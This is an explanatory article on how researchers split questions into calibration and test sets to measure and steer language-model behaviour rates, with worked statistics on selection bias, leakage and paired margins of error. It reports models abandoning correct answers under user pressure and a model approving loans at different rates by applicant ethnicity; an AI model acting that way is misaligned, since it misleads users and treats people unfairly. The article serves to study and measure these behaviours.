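# Calibration and held-out test splits for measuring how often language models show a behaviour

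## What calibration and test splits do

Researchers who study language model behaviour often divide a set of questions in two before they run anything. They use the first part, the calibration split, to look for something inside the model that they can change, either a pattern of activity that goes with the behaviour or the components that seem to produce it. They use the second part, the test split, only to measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after the change. The practice comes from ordinary machine learning, where developers fit a model on one set of data and score it on another.

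Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user regardless of the facts, makes a convenient example. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, illustrate it with a question about the occupation of Brendan Canty. The model answers, correctly, that he is a musician. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and offers no reason. The model then answers that Canty is a poet. Repeat this over many questions, count how often the model drops a correct answer, and the result is a rate. (In the experiments themselves the user's message also names a particular wrong answer, which probably pushes harder than bare doubt.)

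### Which questions count

An item, the unit that a researcher samples, is one question or prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. A behavioural rate is the share of eligible items on which the model shows a defined behaviour. If the behaviour is dropping a correct answer, for example, only the items that the model first answered correctly are eligible and count in the denominator.

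That can remove most of a question set. Ma and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 1,000 questions from PopQA, a collection about lesser-known people and things. It answered 35.1% correctly, which leaves about 351 eligible items, and it abandoned the correct answer on 60.1% of those, or about 211. Dividing the same 211 by all 1,000 questions would give a rate of 21%.

Both conventions are in use. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that false pressure moved a model from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 19.4% of trials on average, against 6.1% in the other direction. These are shares of all trials, so they aren't comparable with the 60.1%. The same is true of an earlier result cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped the answer on 46% of classifications across ten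 models and seven tasks.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes the clearest case for counting only items the model initially answered correctly. It sorts trials into four cells by whether the first answer was right and whether the model kept it under pressure. A model that starts out wrong and then defers has failed on knowledge as well as on firmness. If the rate includes those trials, a model may look more sycophantic in, say, a language it handles badly, when much of the difference is ignorance. But under this restriction, an intervention that changes first answers also changes which items are eligible, so the rates before and after it may rest on somewhat different questions.

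### What a researcher takes from the calibration split

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a vector of the same length, usually the difference between two averages. In the running example, a researcher runs the model on each eligible calibration item with and without the user's objection, records the activations at the same place both times, and subtracts one average from the other. If objections shift the activations in a consistent way, the difference captures that shift. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model answers other questions, which may make the model yield more or less often.

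An attribution is a score for how much a single component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between positions in the text), contributes to the behaviour. Activation patching measures this directly. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as replacing the output of only one component and seeing how the model then behaves. This takes a separate run for every component on every item. Of the models that Ma and colleagues studied, the one with the fewest neurons has 229,376, so 351 items would need about 80 million runs. Researchers therefore mostly use attribution patching, a linear approximation based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each component. One common version, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), scores every component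 with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The researcher averages the scores over the items and keeps the highest-ranked components, perhaps the top 50.

Both quantities are averages over the items in the calibration split, so a different draw of questions would give a different direction and a different ranking. Each is therefore an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue for this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they redrew the items and repeated the search for the important connections in a model, two searches shared on average only 56% of the connections that either had found.

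### Twenty useless settings

Measuring a steering direction's effect on the same items used to find it generally gives a biased estimate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the problem for classifiers. Measuring the error of a classifier that was fixed before the test items arrived amounts to estimating an average, and the estimate is unbiased, but it is generally biased if the classifier depends on those items. The same applies to a steering direction because the researcher builds it from the activations on particular questions, so it reflects some of their peculiarities as well as what they share with other questions.

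Choosing among settings is enough to cause the problem, even if nothing is fitted. Suppose a model drops its correct answer on exactly half of all possible eligible items. A researcher tries twenty settings of an intervention, varying the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads. Each setting randomly changes which items the model drops its correct answer on, but leaves the true rate at 50%.

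The researcher tries each of the twenty settings on 100 items. The counts of dropped answers differ only by chance, with 47 for one setting and 54 for another. The lowest of the twenty counts will be about 41 on average, so the best setting appears to cut sycophancy by nine points. There is about a 98% chance that at least one setting appears to cut it by five points or more, and a 44% chance that at least one appears to cut it by ten or more. If the researcher then tests the best setting on 100 new items, the expected count is 50 again.

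*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this effect selection-induced bias. Each candidate's estimate is unbiased before the selection, but the selected candidate's estimate is typically optimistic. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) demonstrates that the bias grows with the number of candidates. In the invented example, five settings would produce an illusory gain of about six points, and a hundred settings would produce one of twelve or thirteen. Using more items reduces the bias, so with 1,000 items per setting, the best of twenty looks only about three points better. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) likewise concludes, through mathematical analysis, that selection bias is mainly a small-sample problem and becomes negligible once one candidate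 is clearly ahead.

The example exaggerates, because most real settings leave the model's answer to most items unchanged. But even if each setting changed the outcome on only one item in ten, again at random, and the researcher compared each item's outcome with and without the intervention (the average of these changes is the paired difference), the best of twenty settings would still look between five and six points better than no intervention.

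The other exaggeration is larger. Real settings are seldom equally good, and when one is truly better than the rest, it tends to score highest on any set of items. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how this affects the bias. They trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run they picked the best of 30 random configurations twice, once by validation score and once by test score. On the three benchmarks they report most fully, picking on the test set raised average test accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the gain was zero in 48% of runs, almost always because the same configuration won both times. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the top model never did.

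This is a fair correction to the textbook warning against tuning on the test set, at least for leaderboards. It is less reassuring for behavioural rates. When everyone on a leaderboard tunes on the test set, their scores improve by similar amounts and the ranking stays the same. A sycophancy study compares a tuned intervention with an untouched model, so only the intervention benefits from that tuning, which distorts the gap the study is trying to measure. Fregonara and colleagues note that comparing models tuned on test data with models tuned on validation data favours the former. They also used random search, and they expect that manual tuning, where a person looks at each result before trying the next setting, could inflate scores more.

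### One set of items, several jobs

A researcher can use reserved items for fitting (computing the direction or the attributions), choosing settings such as the layer and the strength, setting a threshold, or reporting the final rate. A threshold is a cut-off that turns a score into a decision. For instance, a researcher might steer the model only when its activations already lean far enough towards yielding.

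Only the last job, measuring the rate, needs its own items. Fitting a direction and choosing its strength on the same questions may well lead to a poor choice of strength, because a direction tends to look better on the questions it came from. But the poor choice will then show up as a disappointing rate on the test split, provided that the test items resemble the data the system will eventually handle. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes this safeguard for development decisions in general.

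The names for these sets are inconsistent. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* uses a training set for fitting, a "development or validation" set for design decisions and an "evaluation or test" set for reporting. *Machine Learning for Clinical Predictive Analytics* (2019) also calls the development set "hold-out", a name many other writers reserve for the test set. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026), a study of automatic subject indexing, has two development sets besides its training and test sets. "Dev-train" is used to watch for overfitting during training, and "dev-test", which is not a test set despite its name, is used to set thresholds and other parameters. Ma and colleagues use their calibration split to derive the directions and attributions, and also to fine-tune the models, which most people would call training.

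Part of the reason is probably that a steering study starts from a model that has already been trained, so "training set" sounds wrong for the items used to produce a direction. The other reason is that data is scarce. A researcher with a few hundred usable questions uses one file for two or three purposes and names it after whichever purpose came to mind first.

An official release is a part of a dataset that its makers published as training, validation or test data, but researchers can use it for a different purpose. The standard example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers use its validation release as a test set, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, and Fregonara and colleagues found well-known image-recognition code that prints the word "test" beside scores from that release. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that the accuracies in its own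 experiments are validation accuracies unless it states otherwise. How a paper used a set of items is therefore a better guide to the set's role than its name.

A calibration split is a set of items that the researcher used to adjust something. This use of "calibration" can be confused with the probabilistic one, in which a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibration split need not involve calibration in that sense.

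### Biased rates and imprecise rates

A rate from a test split can be biased, or wrong in a consistent direction, if the split is not independent of the intervention. Leakage is any route by which information about test items reaches the direction, the attribution or a setting. One example is picking the best of twenty settings by their results on the test items. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, identifies selecting features on a whole dataset before splitting it as a particularly common error. The equivalent in steering is to rank attention heads using all the questions and then split the questions. Information can also leak less obviously through clusters, which are groups of items that share a source, such as two questions about the same passage. If one of those questions is in each split, the test item is only partly new.

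A rate can also be imprecise because the test split is small. If we measure one of the earlier useless settings, picked in advance, on 100 fresh items, the result will average 50% over many repeats, but a single result will typically be off by about five points in either direction. This typical error is called the standard error. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a result of 50% on 100 items, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Coverage is how often a given type of interval actually contains the true value, which can be checked by simulation. Imprecision can hide real effects as easily as it can suggest false ones. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. With 100 items, a real five-point reduction in sycophancy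 would often go undetected.

Collecting more items makes the estimate more precise. It does little to fix a leak such as shared passages if the new items come from the same passages, and the interval then narrows around a wrong value. More items partly correct for selection, since the illusory gain from picking the best of twenty settings shrank when each setting had 1,000 items. The calibration and test splits also draw on the same questions, so each item added to the calibration split makes the direction slightly steadier but leaves one fewer for measuring the rate. In the PopQA example, only about one question in three was eligible to begin with.

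## How published studies fit directions on one split and report rates on another

Published steering studies mostly follow the same order. Researchers compute a direction or rank components on the calibration split, choose a layer and a strength, and then run the model on the test split without changing anything. The studies differ most in how they divide the questions and what they compare the steered model with.

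### Dividing the questions

The simplest method is to divide the questions at random, as Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did in *Inference-Time Intervention* when they split the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into two halves. TruthfulQA collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, divided the same questions into parts of 491, 163 and 163 and stratified them by category, so that each of the 38 categories makes up about the same share of all three parts. Some categories have fewer than ten questions, so a random draw could easily leave one out of a 163-question test split.

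Grouping instead keeps related items together in one part of the split. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used it in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, where they trained a small model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The inputs 1, 2, 6, 8, 25, 50 and 2, 3, 6, 8, 25, 50 make different problems, but if the target is 202, the answer to both is 2 + (8 × 25), and the worked solutions are nearly identical. A random split could put one problem in the calibration part and the other in the test part, so the researchers put all problems with the same target in the same part.

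In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also kept related examples together when splitting pairs of social judgements. In one pair, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They put all pairs with the same setting and behaviour in one part, and a check found no pair, group or individual description in more than one part. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied whether models refuse questions that a picture can't answer. They split their data by image, so no image was in more than one part.

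A stratified split tests a direction on new questions of familiar kinds. Grouping TruthfulQA by category instead would make the test harder, because a direction built from questions about conspiracies, for example, would have to work on questions about the weather. Grouping also leaves fewer separate units than items. The targets in the arithmetic game run from 100 to 999, so the 115,367 worked solutions that Nwadike and colleagues analysed come from at most 900 groups.

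| Study | Fitting the direction | Choosing settings | Testing | How items were divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | about 408 questions, twice | 81 questions | all 817 questions, in two halves | at random |
| Kaneko and colleagues | 491 questions | 163 questions | 163 questions | stratified by category |
| Suresh and colleagues | 5,000 examples | 250 examples | 900 questions on 176 images | no shared images |
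| Gao and colleagues | up to 2,048 pairs for each of three contrasts | fixed beforehand in the main test | 1,536 pairs | by setting and behaviour |
| Nwadike and colleagues | 83,354 solutions | 15,899 solutions | 256 or 512 problems per condition | by target number |

### From activations to a direction

The researcher next runs the unmodified model on the calibration items and records its activations at one layer and one position in the text. Suresh and colleagues recorded them at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the input. They then sorted the items by what the model did, with the refused items in a set $R$ and the answered items in a set $A$. If $h_{i,\ell}$ is the list of activations for item $i$ at layer $\ell$, the direction is

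$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_{i,\ell} \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_{i,\ell}.$$

That is, the average over refused items minus the average over answered ones. To steer, they add a multiple of it, scaled to unit length, while the model generates text:

$$h'_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell} + \alpha\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength.

The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between their averages also reflects any other ways the sets differ. If a model mostly refuses philosophical questions and mostly answers questions with a false premise, part of $v_\ell$ will represent philosophical content. Suresh and colleagues limited this by matching the sets on question category. The number of refusals also limits how precisely the average over $R$ can be estimated. InternVL3-2B, one of their three models, refused only 13.9% of the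 test questions when it had no instruction to refuse. If it refused a similar share of the 5,000 construction examples, only about 700 were refusals.

In the sycophancy example, each question appears both with and without the user's objection, so the researcher can subtract within pairs. Gao and colleagues use this paired form:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\right).$$

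Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the two versions of item $i$. The arithmetic is the same as before if every item appears once on each side. The advantage is that what the two versions share, such as the question's subject, largely cancels.

Gao and colleagues usually took activations just before the model answered, after it had processed the answer options. When they took them from the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the main effect they were tracking fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

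Instead of taking a difference of means, a researcher can train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of activation apart and use its weights as the direction. Li and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA-7B, scoring the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering with the probe direction raised the score to 34.8%, and steering with the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. So the direction that best separates two kinds of activation isn't necessarily the one that best changes the model's behaviour.

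In the arithmetic game, probes could predict by the end of a worked solution whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But Nwadike and colleagues found no direction that consistently made the answers better. Only the second result is about the model's behaviour, although both come from held-out problems.

### Ranking components by gradient

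Some studies look for the neurons or attention heads behind a behaviour, either alongside a direction or instead of one. Attribution patching estimates how the behaviour would change if the researcher replaced one component's activation with its value from a different prompt.

Let $x_i$ be a question followed by the user's objection, and $x_i'$ the same question without it. Let $m$ be a number that stands for the behaviour, such as the model's raw score for the user's wrong answer minus its raw score for the correct one. If $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, the attribution is

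$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_c(x_i') - a_c(x_i)\right)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\right|_{x_i}.$$

The term in brackets is how much the activation would change, and the gradient is how much $m$ changes per unit of activation, measured at the activation's current value. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 with the objection and 0.5 without it, and the gradient is 0.1. The predicted change in $m$ is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.1 = −0.15, so undoing the objection's effect on this neuron should make the wrong answer slightly less likely.

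The gradient approximates the true effect by a straight line. This works well if the activation moves only a little or $m$ changes at a steady rate. If the effect levels off after a short distance, the formula overstates it. If $m$ is flat at the starting point and changes sharply further on, the formula can miss an important component. Averaging can also hide effects, since a neuron that increases yielding on half the questions and decreases it on the other half will score close to zero.

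Researchers can check the approximation by actually making some of the changes. Gao and colleagues did this for a related use of gradients, predicting how steering would shift a model's preference between answer letters. On validation prompts, the average correlation between predicted and observed effects ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. That's good support for ranking by gradient, but even highly correlated predictions can all be too large or all too small. So it's sensible to actually patch the top 50 components before relying on the size of their scores.

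Li and colleagues ranked attention heads by probe accuracy, without using gradients. They took half of TruthfulQA, trained a probe on each head with four-fifths of that half (about 326 questions), and measured its accuracy on the remaining 82 or so. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The top accuracies will be somewhat too high, because selecting the highest scores favours those raised by chance. This doesn't bias the final rate, which comes from the other half of TruthfulQA.

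### Choosing settings and then leaving them alone

Researchers still need to choose a layer and a steering strength. Suresh and colleagues used their 250 validation examples to choose the kind of direction, the layer and the strength. They chose layers 16, 9 and 18 for their three models, with strengths of 6, 8 and 8, and kept these settings for all seven test conditions, which varied the instruction about refusing and its place in the prompt. Kaneko and colleagues chose their steering strengths on the 163 development questions and used the test questions only after every setting was final.

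Researchers can also fix the layer and strength in advance, as Gao and colleagues did for their main test. They used the layer nearest to three-quarters of the way through each model and a strength of 0.8. This avoids selection bias and saves validation items, but the layer may be a poor choice.

The strengths in these papers aren't comparable because they are in different units. Gao and colleagues multiply the raw direction by 0.8. Suresh and colleagues first scale the direction to length one, so their strength of 8 is a distance. Li and colleagues use a strength of 15, measured in standard deviations of the activations along the direction.

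The scoring rule also needs to stay fixed. In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the TruthfulQA test on LLaMA-7B and measured 21.2% for the unsteered model, compared with the 30.5% reported by Li and colleagues. The steered model reached 26.5%, well below any of the earlier figures for a difference of means. Both groups used fine-tuned language models to judge the answers, but the original GPT-3 judges were no longer available. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the replacement judges. If so, changing the judge moved the baseline by about nine points, almost as much as the original steering did. A rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an intervention in another, even when the questions and the model are the same.

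### What to compare the steered model with

A researcher runs the test items through the unmodified model and the steered model and compares the answers item by item. On the 900 test questions, steering raised the refusal rate by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points for every model and condition that Suresh and colleagues tried. They computed 21 confidence intervals by resampling whole images 10,000 times, keeping all the questions about an image together, and 20 of the intervals excluded zero. All 900 questions count in the denominator because the dataset defines them as unanswerable regardless of the model's answer.

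Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction may disturb the model and change its answers, so a rise in refusals doesn't by itself show that the direction is related to refusing. One check is to try a random direction of the same length. A stricter check uses a shuffled-label direction. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "refused" and "answered" among the calibration items, keeping the number of each the same within every category, and recomputes the difference of means. This uses the same items and the same calculation, but shuffling removes the connection between the labels and the behaviour.

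Suresh and colleagues made one control of each kind per model. The real direction produced between 4.9 and 11.9 points more refusal than the controls, and all 12 intervals excluded zero. This is convincing evidence that the real direction produces more refusal than these particular controls, but weaker evidence about random directions in general, because another draw might have given a different result. They also ran the controls in only two of the seven conditions. They acknowledge both limits.

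Subtracting the published figures shows that the controls left refusal unchanged or lowered it, by up to 3.6 points. Where they lowered it, the effect looks larger against a control than against the unmodified model. For InternVL3-2B with an instruction to refuse when the picture gives too little evidence, the difference is 11.9 points against the random direction and 8.3 points against no steering. The 8.3-point difference is the one to quote for how much the behaviour changed, since the comparison with the random direction is evidence about whether the direction is special.

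Whether to tune the controls is harder to decide. Li and colleagues searched for the best strength for each direction separately, including the random one, which then scored 31.2% against the baseline of 30.5%. Suresh and colleagues gave the controls the layer and strength that suited the real direction. Their comparison shows that an equally large push at the same layer isn't enough to produce the effect. A random direction with its own best settings might do better, though Li and colleagues' result suggests not by much.

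None of these controls would reveal a shortcut that the calibration and test items share. Gao and colleagues built directions from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. On unseen items in the same format, steering towards a label had a strong effect of 4.63 on their log-likelihood scale, after they subtracted the effect of random directions. They then reassigned the letters and kept the directions fixed. Steering mostly moved the model towards the old letters, whereas directions that had captured the labels should have moved it towards whichever letter now stood for the intended label. The effects on the old letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13 under all five reassignments, while the effects on the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In two of the five, steering pushed the model away from the intended label.

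Keeping groups apart couldn't have prevented this, because every item in every part used the same letters. It doesn't always happen, since the labels had the stronger effect on another dataset of social judgements. But it's a good reason to hold out a format as well as a set of questions, and free-text answers are an obvious choice. When Gao and colleagues tested published directions on two Llama-2 models, the sycophancy direction didn't raise sycophancy on the multiple-choice measure but raised it by 1.11 points, on a ten-point scale, in free text. The refusal direction produced a large gain on multiple choice and no increase in free text.

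### Testing every question

Kaneko and colleagues used 654 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions for fitting and tuning and reported results on the other 163. Li and colleagues tested all 817 by two-fold cross-validation, which statisticians also call cross-fitting when it is used to keep fitting and estimation separate. They built a direction from the first half of the questions, used it to steer the model on the second half, then swapped the halves and pooled the answers. Within each calibration half, they used the 4:1 division to rank the heads, then recomputed the directions from the whole half.

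Every question is therefore tested with a direction fitted without it. This is a large gain for a small dataset, because the test covers five times as many questions as the 163-question split.

The two halves now give two different interventions, each with its own direction and set of 48 heads. The pooled score doesn't describe either one. If one direction scored 47% and the other 38%, the pooled figure would be about 42%, but neither steered model would have that rate. The pooled score is better understood as an estimate of how well the method does when it has about 408 questions to learn from. The two scores also aren't quite independent, because the questions that test each direction were used to produce the other.

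Releasing a steered model requires picking one direction. The natural choice is to refit on all 817 questions, but that leaves no unseen questions to test the direction on. Using ten folds would help somewhat, because each direction would be fitted on about 735 questions and would probably be closer to the final one, but it would still produce ten directions instead of one.

Judging by Li and colleagues' results, directions can differ considerably. Over five runs with different random seeds, the steered model's score had a standard deviation of 0.0495. They don't give the unit, but it must be a proportion, since some other values in the table would amount to less than one question if they were percentages. The standard deviation is therefore about five percentage points, compared with a gain of roughly twelve. They describe the results as quite stable, which seems generous, although the gain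 is still much too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

Li and colleagues may also have chosen their settings using a small share of the test questions. They picked the number of heads and the strength by trying different values on 81 TruthfulQA questions, a random 5% of the dataset for fitting and another 5% for validation. They then divided TruthfulQA into halves for cross-validation, and they don't mention removing those 81. If they left them in, each one also counted once as a test question. Their statement that no test samples went into finding the directions can still be true, since it doesn't cover the choice of settings.

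The effect is probably small. The 81 questions are a tenth of the total, so even if tuning inflated the score on them by ten points, the pooled score would rise by about one. Setting the 81 aside and cross-validating on the other 736 would have removed the doubt with little drawback.

### Evaluations are not items

The largest number in a study's description is often the number of evaluations, or scored test runs. Nwadike and colleagues report 68,096 paired evaluations, each comparing a steered and an unsteered attempt at the same problem. These cover 236 conditions, which differ in the kind of direction, component, position and strength, among other settings. Each condition used 256 or 512 problems, so 206 conditions must have used 256 and 30 must have used 512 to reach that total.

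The problems came from a test pool of 16,114, and the same problem could appear under several conditions, so each problem used appeared at least four times on average. If every condition drew on the same list, there may have been as few as 512 different problems.

Testing many conditions makes it unlikely that steering failed only because the study missed the right layer or strength, but it doesn't make the result for any one condition more precise. In the experiments that varied the number of steered attention heads, each condition used 256 problems, some of which the model already solved without steering. No condition turned more than 5 wrong answers into correct ones, and one that corrected 5 also spoiled 4 correct answers, for a net gain of one problem. The evidence on whether the true effect in that condition is zero or a one-point improvement comes only from those 256 problems, and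 rerunning them at a different strength doesn't add to them. Nwadike and colleagues treat these samples as a first look, to decide whether an effect deserves a run on the full test pool.

The same distinction applies to the other designs. Gao and colleagues tested 1,536 pairs under 108 combinations of letters, labels and row order. This gives 165,888 combinations per model, but still only 1,536 pairs, which come from a smaller number of groups. Suresh and colleagues found no refusals in 704 requests to describe a picture, but these were four wordings of the request for each of 176 pictures. Kaneko and colleagues average their results over five random seeds but keep the same division of the questions. Averaging reduces the variation from training, but not the variation from which questions were drawn, because all five runs use the same 163 test questions.

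## What sampling theory says a thousand items can show

A test split of 1,000 items measures a behavioural rate to within about three percentage points, as long as all 1,000 count towards the rate and each is an independent random draw. These conditions often fail, because only some of the items count or because they come in related groups. When a steered model is compared with an unmodified one, the precision depends on how many answers change, so the calculation is slightly different. The same theory gives opinion polls their margins of error, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to language model evaluations.

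### The standard error of a rate

Give an item a score of 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and call the true rate $p$. A randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability $p$, which puts it $1-p$ above the average, and 0 with probability $1-p$, which puts it $p$ below. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. The observed rate is this total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

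$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With enough items, the observed rate follows a bell curve around the true rate, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 times the standard error. The true $p$ is unknown, so researchers use the observed rate in its place. If a model drops its correct answer on 500 of 1,000 eligible items, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, and the margin is 3.1 points. The same calculation gives these 95% margins, in percentage points:

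| Eligible items | Rate of 50% | Rate of 30% | Rate of 10% | Rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 163 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 254 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a 50% rate, going from 120 items to 500 reduces the margin by 4.5 points, while going from 1,000 to 4,000 reduces it by only 1.6.

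Rarer behaviours have smaller margins in percentage points but larger margins relative to the rate. A margin of 0.6 points is more than half of a 1% rate, so 1,000 items can show that a behaviour is rare but can't distinguish well between 0.6% and 1.4%. The table's margin for 120 items and a 1% rate is less reliable, because the researcher expects to see the behaviour only about once and the bell curve is a poor approximation for such a small count.

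The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from a much larger population of questions. Miller calls this a super-population and describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short summary of his paper, calls it a "question universe". The true rate is the model's average over this population. The population's size hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 1,000 questions drawn from a hundred thousand give almost the same margin as 1,000 drawn from a hundred million.

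### When only some items count

The $n$ in the formula is the number of items in the denominator of the rate. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the model first answers 250 of them correctly, and it drops 125 of those answers when the user objects. The rate is 50%. The model had no correct answer to drop on the other 750 questions, so $n$ is 250 and the margin is 6.2 points, instead of the 3.1 points it would be with an $n$ of 1,000. To get a margin of 3.1 points, the researcher would have to ask about 4,000 questions. The PopQA rate of 60.1% for Llama-3.1-8B comes from about 351 answers, so its margin is about five points.

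If a share $q$ of the items is eligible, the margin is $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as large as it would be if all of them were. The researcher can only guess $q$ before running the model. Chance variation in the number of eligible items has little effect on the margin. If the true share is 25%, between about 223 and 277 of 1,000 questions will usually be eligible, and the margin will be between 5.9 and 6.6 points. Misjudging the model's knowledge has a larger effect. If the model can answer only 12% of the questions, 120 items remain and the margin is 8.9 points. A small pilot run would let the researcher catch this error before the full run.

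Dividing the 125 dropped answers by all 1,000 questions gives a rate of 12.5% with a margin of 2.0 points. This margin is smaller in points but larger relative to the rate, at 16% compared with 12% before. The new rate depends both on how often the model knows the answer and on how often it then drops it, so it includes the uncertainty in both.

### Counting the items that change

Usually the researcher wants to know how much an intervention changes a rate. If the rates before and after came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

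$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

For two rates near 50%, each from 1,000 items, this gives a margin of error of 4.4 points on the difference. But in a steering study both versions of the model normally answer the same questions, so the researcher can compare them item by item.

Let $b$ be the number of items on which the intervention stops the behaviour and $c$ the number on which it starts it. The rate falls by $(b-c)/n$, and items that don't change have no effect on this difference. Its standard error is

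$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the model drops its correct answer on 500 of 1,000 eligible items without steering and on 460 with it. If steering stopped the behaviour on 120 items and started it on 80, the reduction is 4.0 points with a margin of 2.8. If it stopped the behaviour on 50 items and started it on 10, the reduction is still 4.0 points but the margin is 1.5. The unpaired margin is 4.4 points in both cases, and a researcher who used it would conclude that steering might have done nothing. Since the rates are 50% and 46% in both cases, papers should also report $b$ and $c$.

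The paired margin is usually smaller because the model yields on some questions with or without steering, and never yields on others. Having more of the first kind in a sample raises both rates equally, so subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect. In Miller's terms, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. When both sets have the same variance and a correlation of $r$, the paired standard error is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the unpaired one. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 when comparing different frontier models on popular evaluations, which would make the margin 16% to 45% smaller. A model and a lightly steered copy of it probably agree even more. Pairing can also make the margin larger if the intervention reverses most answers. With rates near 50%, this happens when more than half of the answers change.

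Ignoring the pairing can make real effects look doubtful. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 study, tested whether a single detail about an applicant, such as ethnicity, changed a model's decision on a job, loan or university application. In 1,490 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. The paper gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points, but it uses the Agresti–Caffo method, which is for two independent samples. The paper also reports a paired test, whose result implies a margin of about 1.6 points, half that of the published interval. Of the 52 effects that the paired tests detected, 17 have published intervals that include zero, probably because the intervals are too wide.

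### What a test can detect

The minimum detectable effect is larger than the margin of error. If the true change equals the margin, the test will miss it about half the time, because about half of all samples will give a smaller estimate. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

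Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ describe how much each model's score on the same question varies from one answer to the next, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers collected per question.

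In his worked example, Miller wants to detect a difference of three percentage points. He assumes that the scores are continuous and free of random noise, as when each score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so both $\sigma$ terms are zero. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions, and he recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

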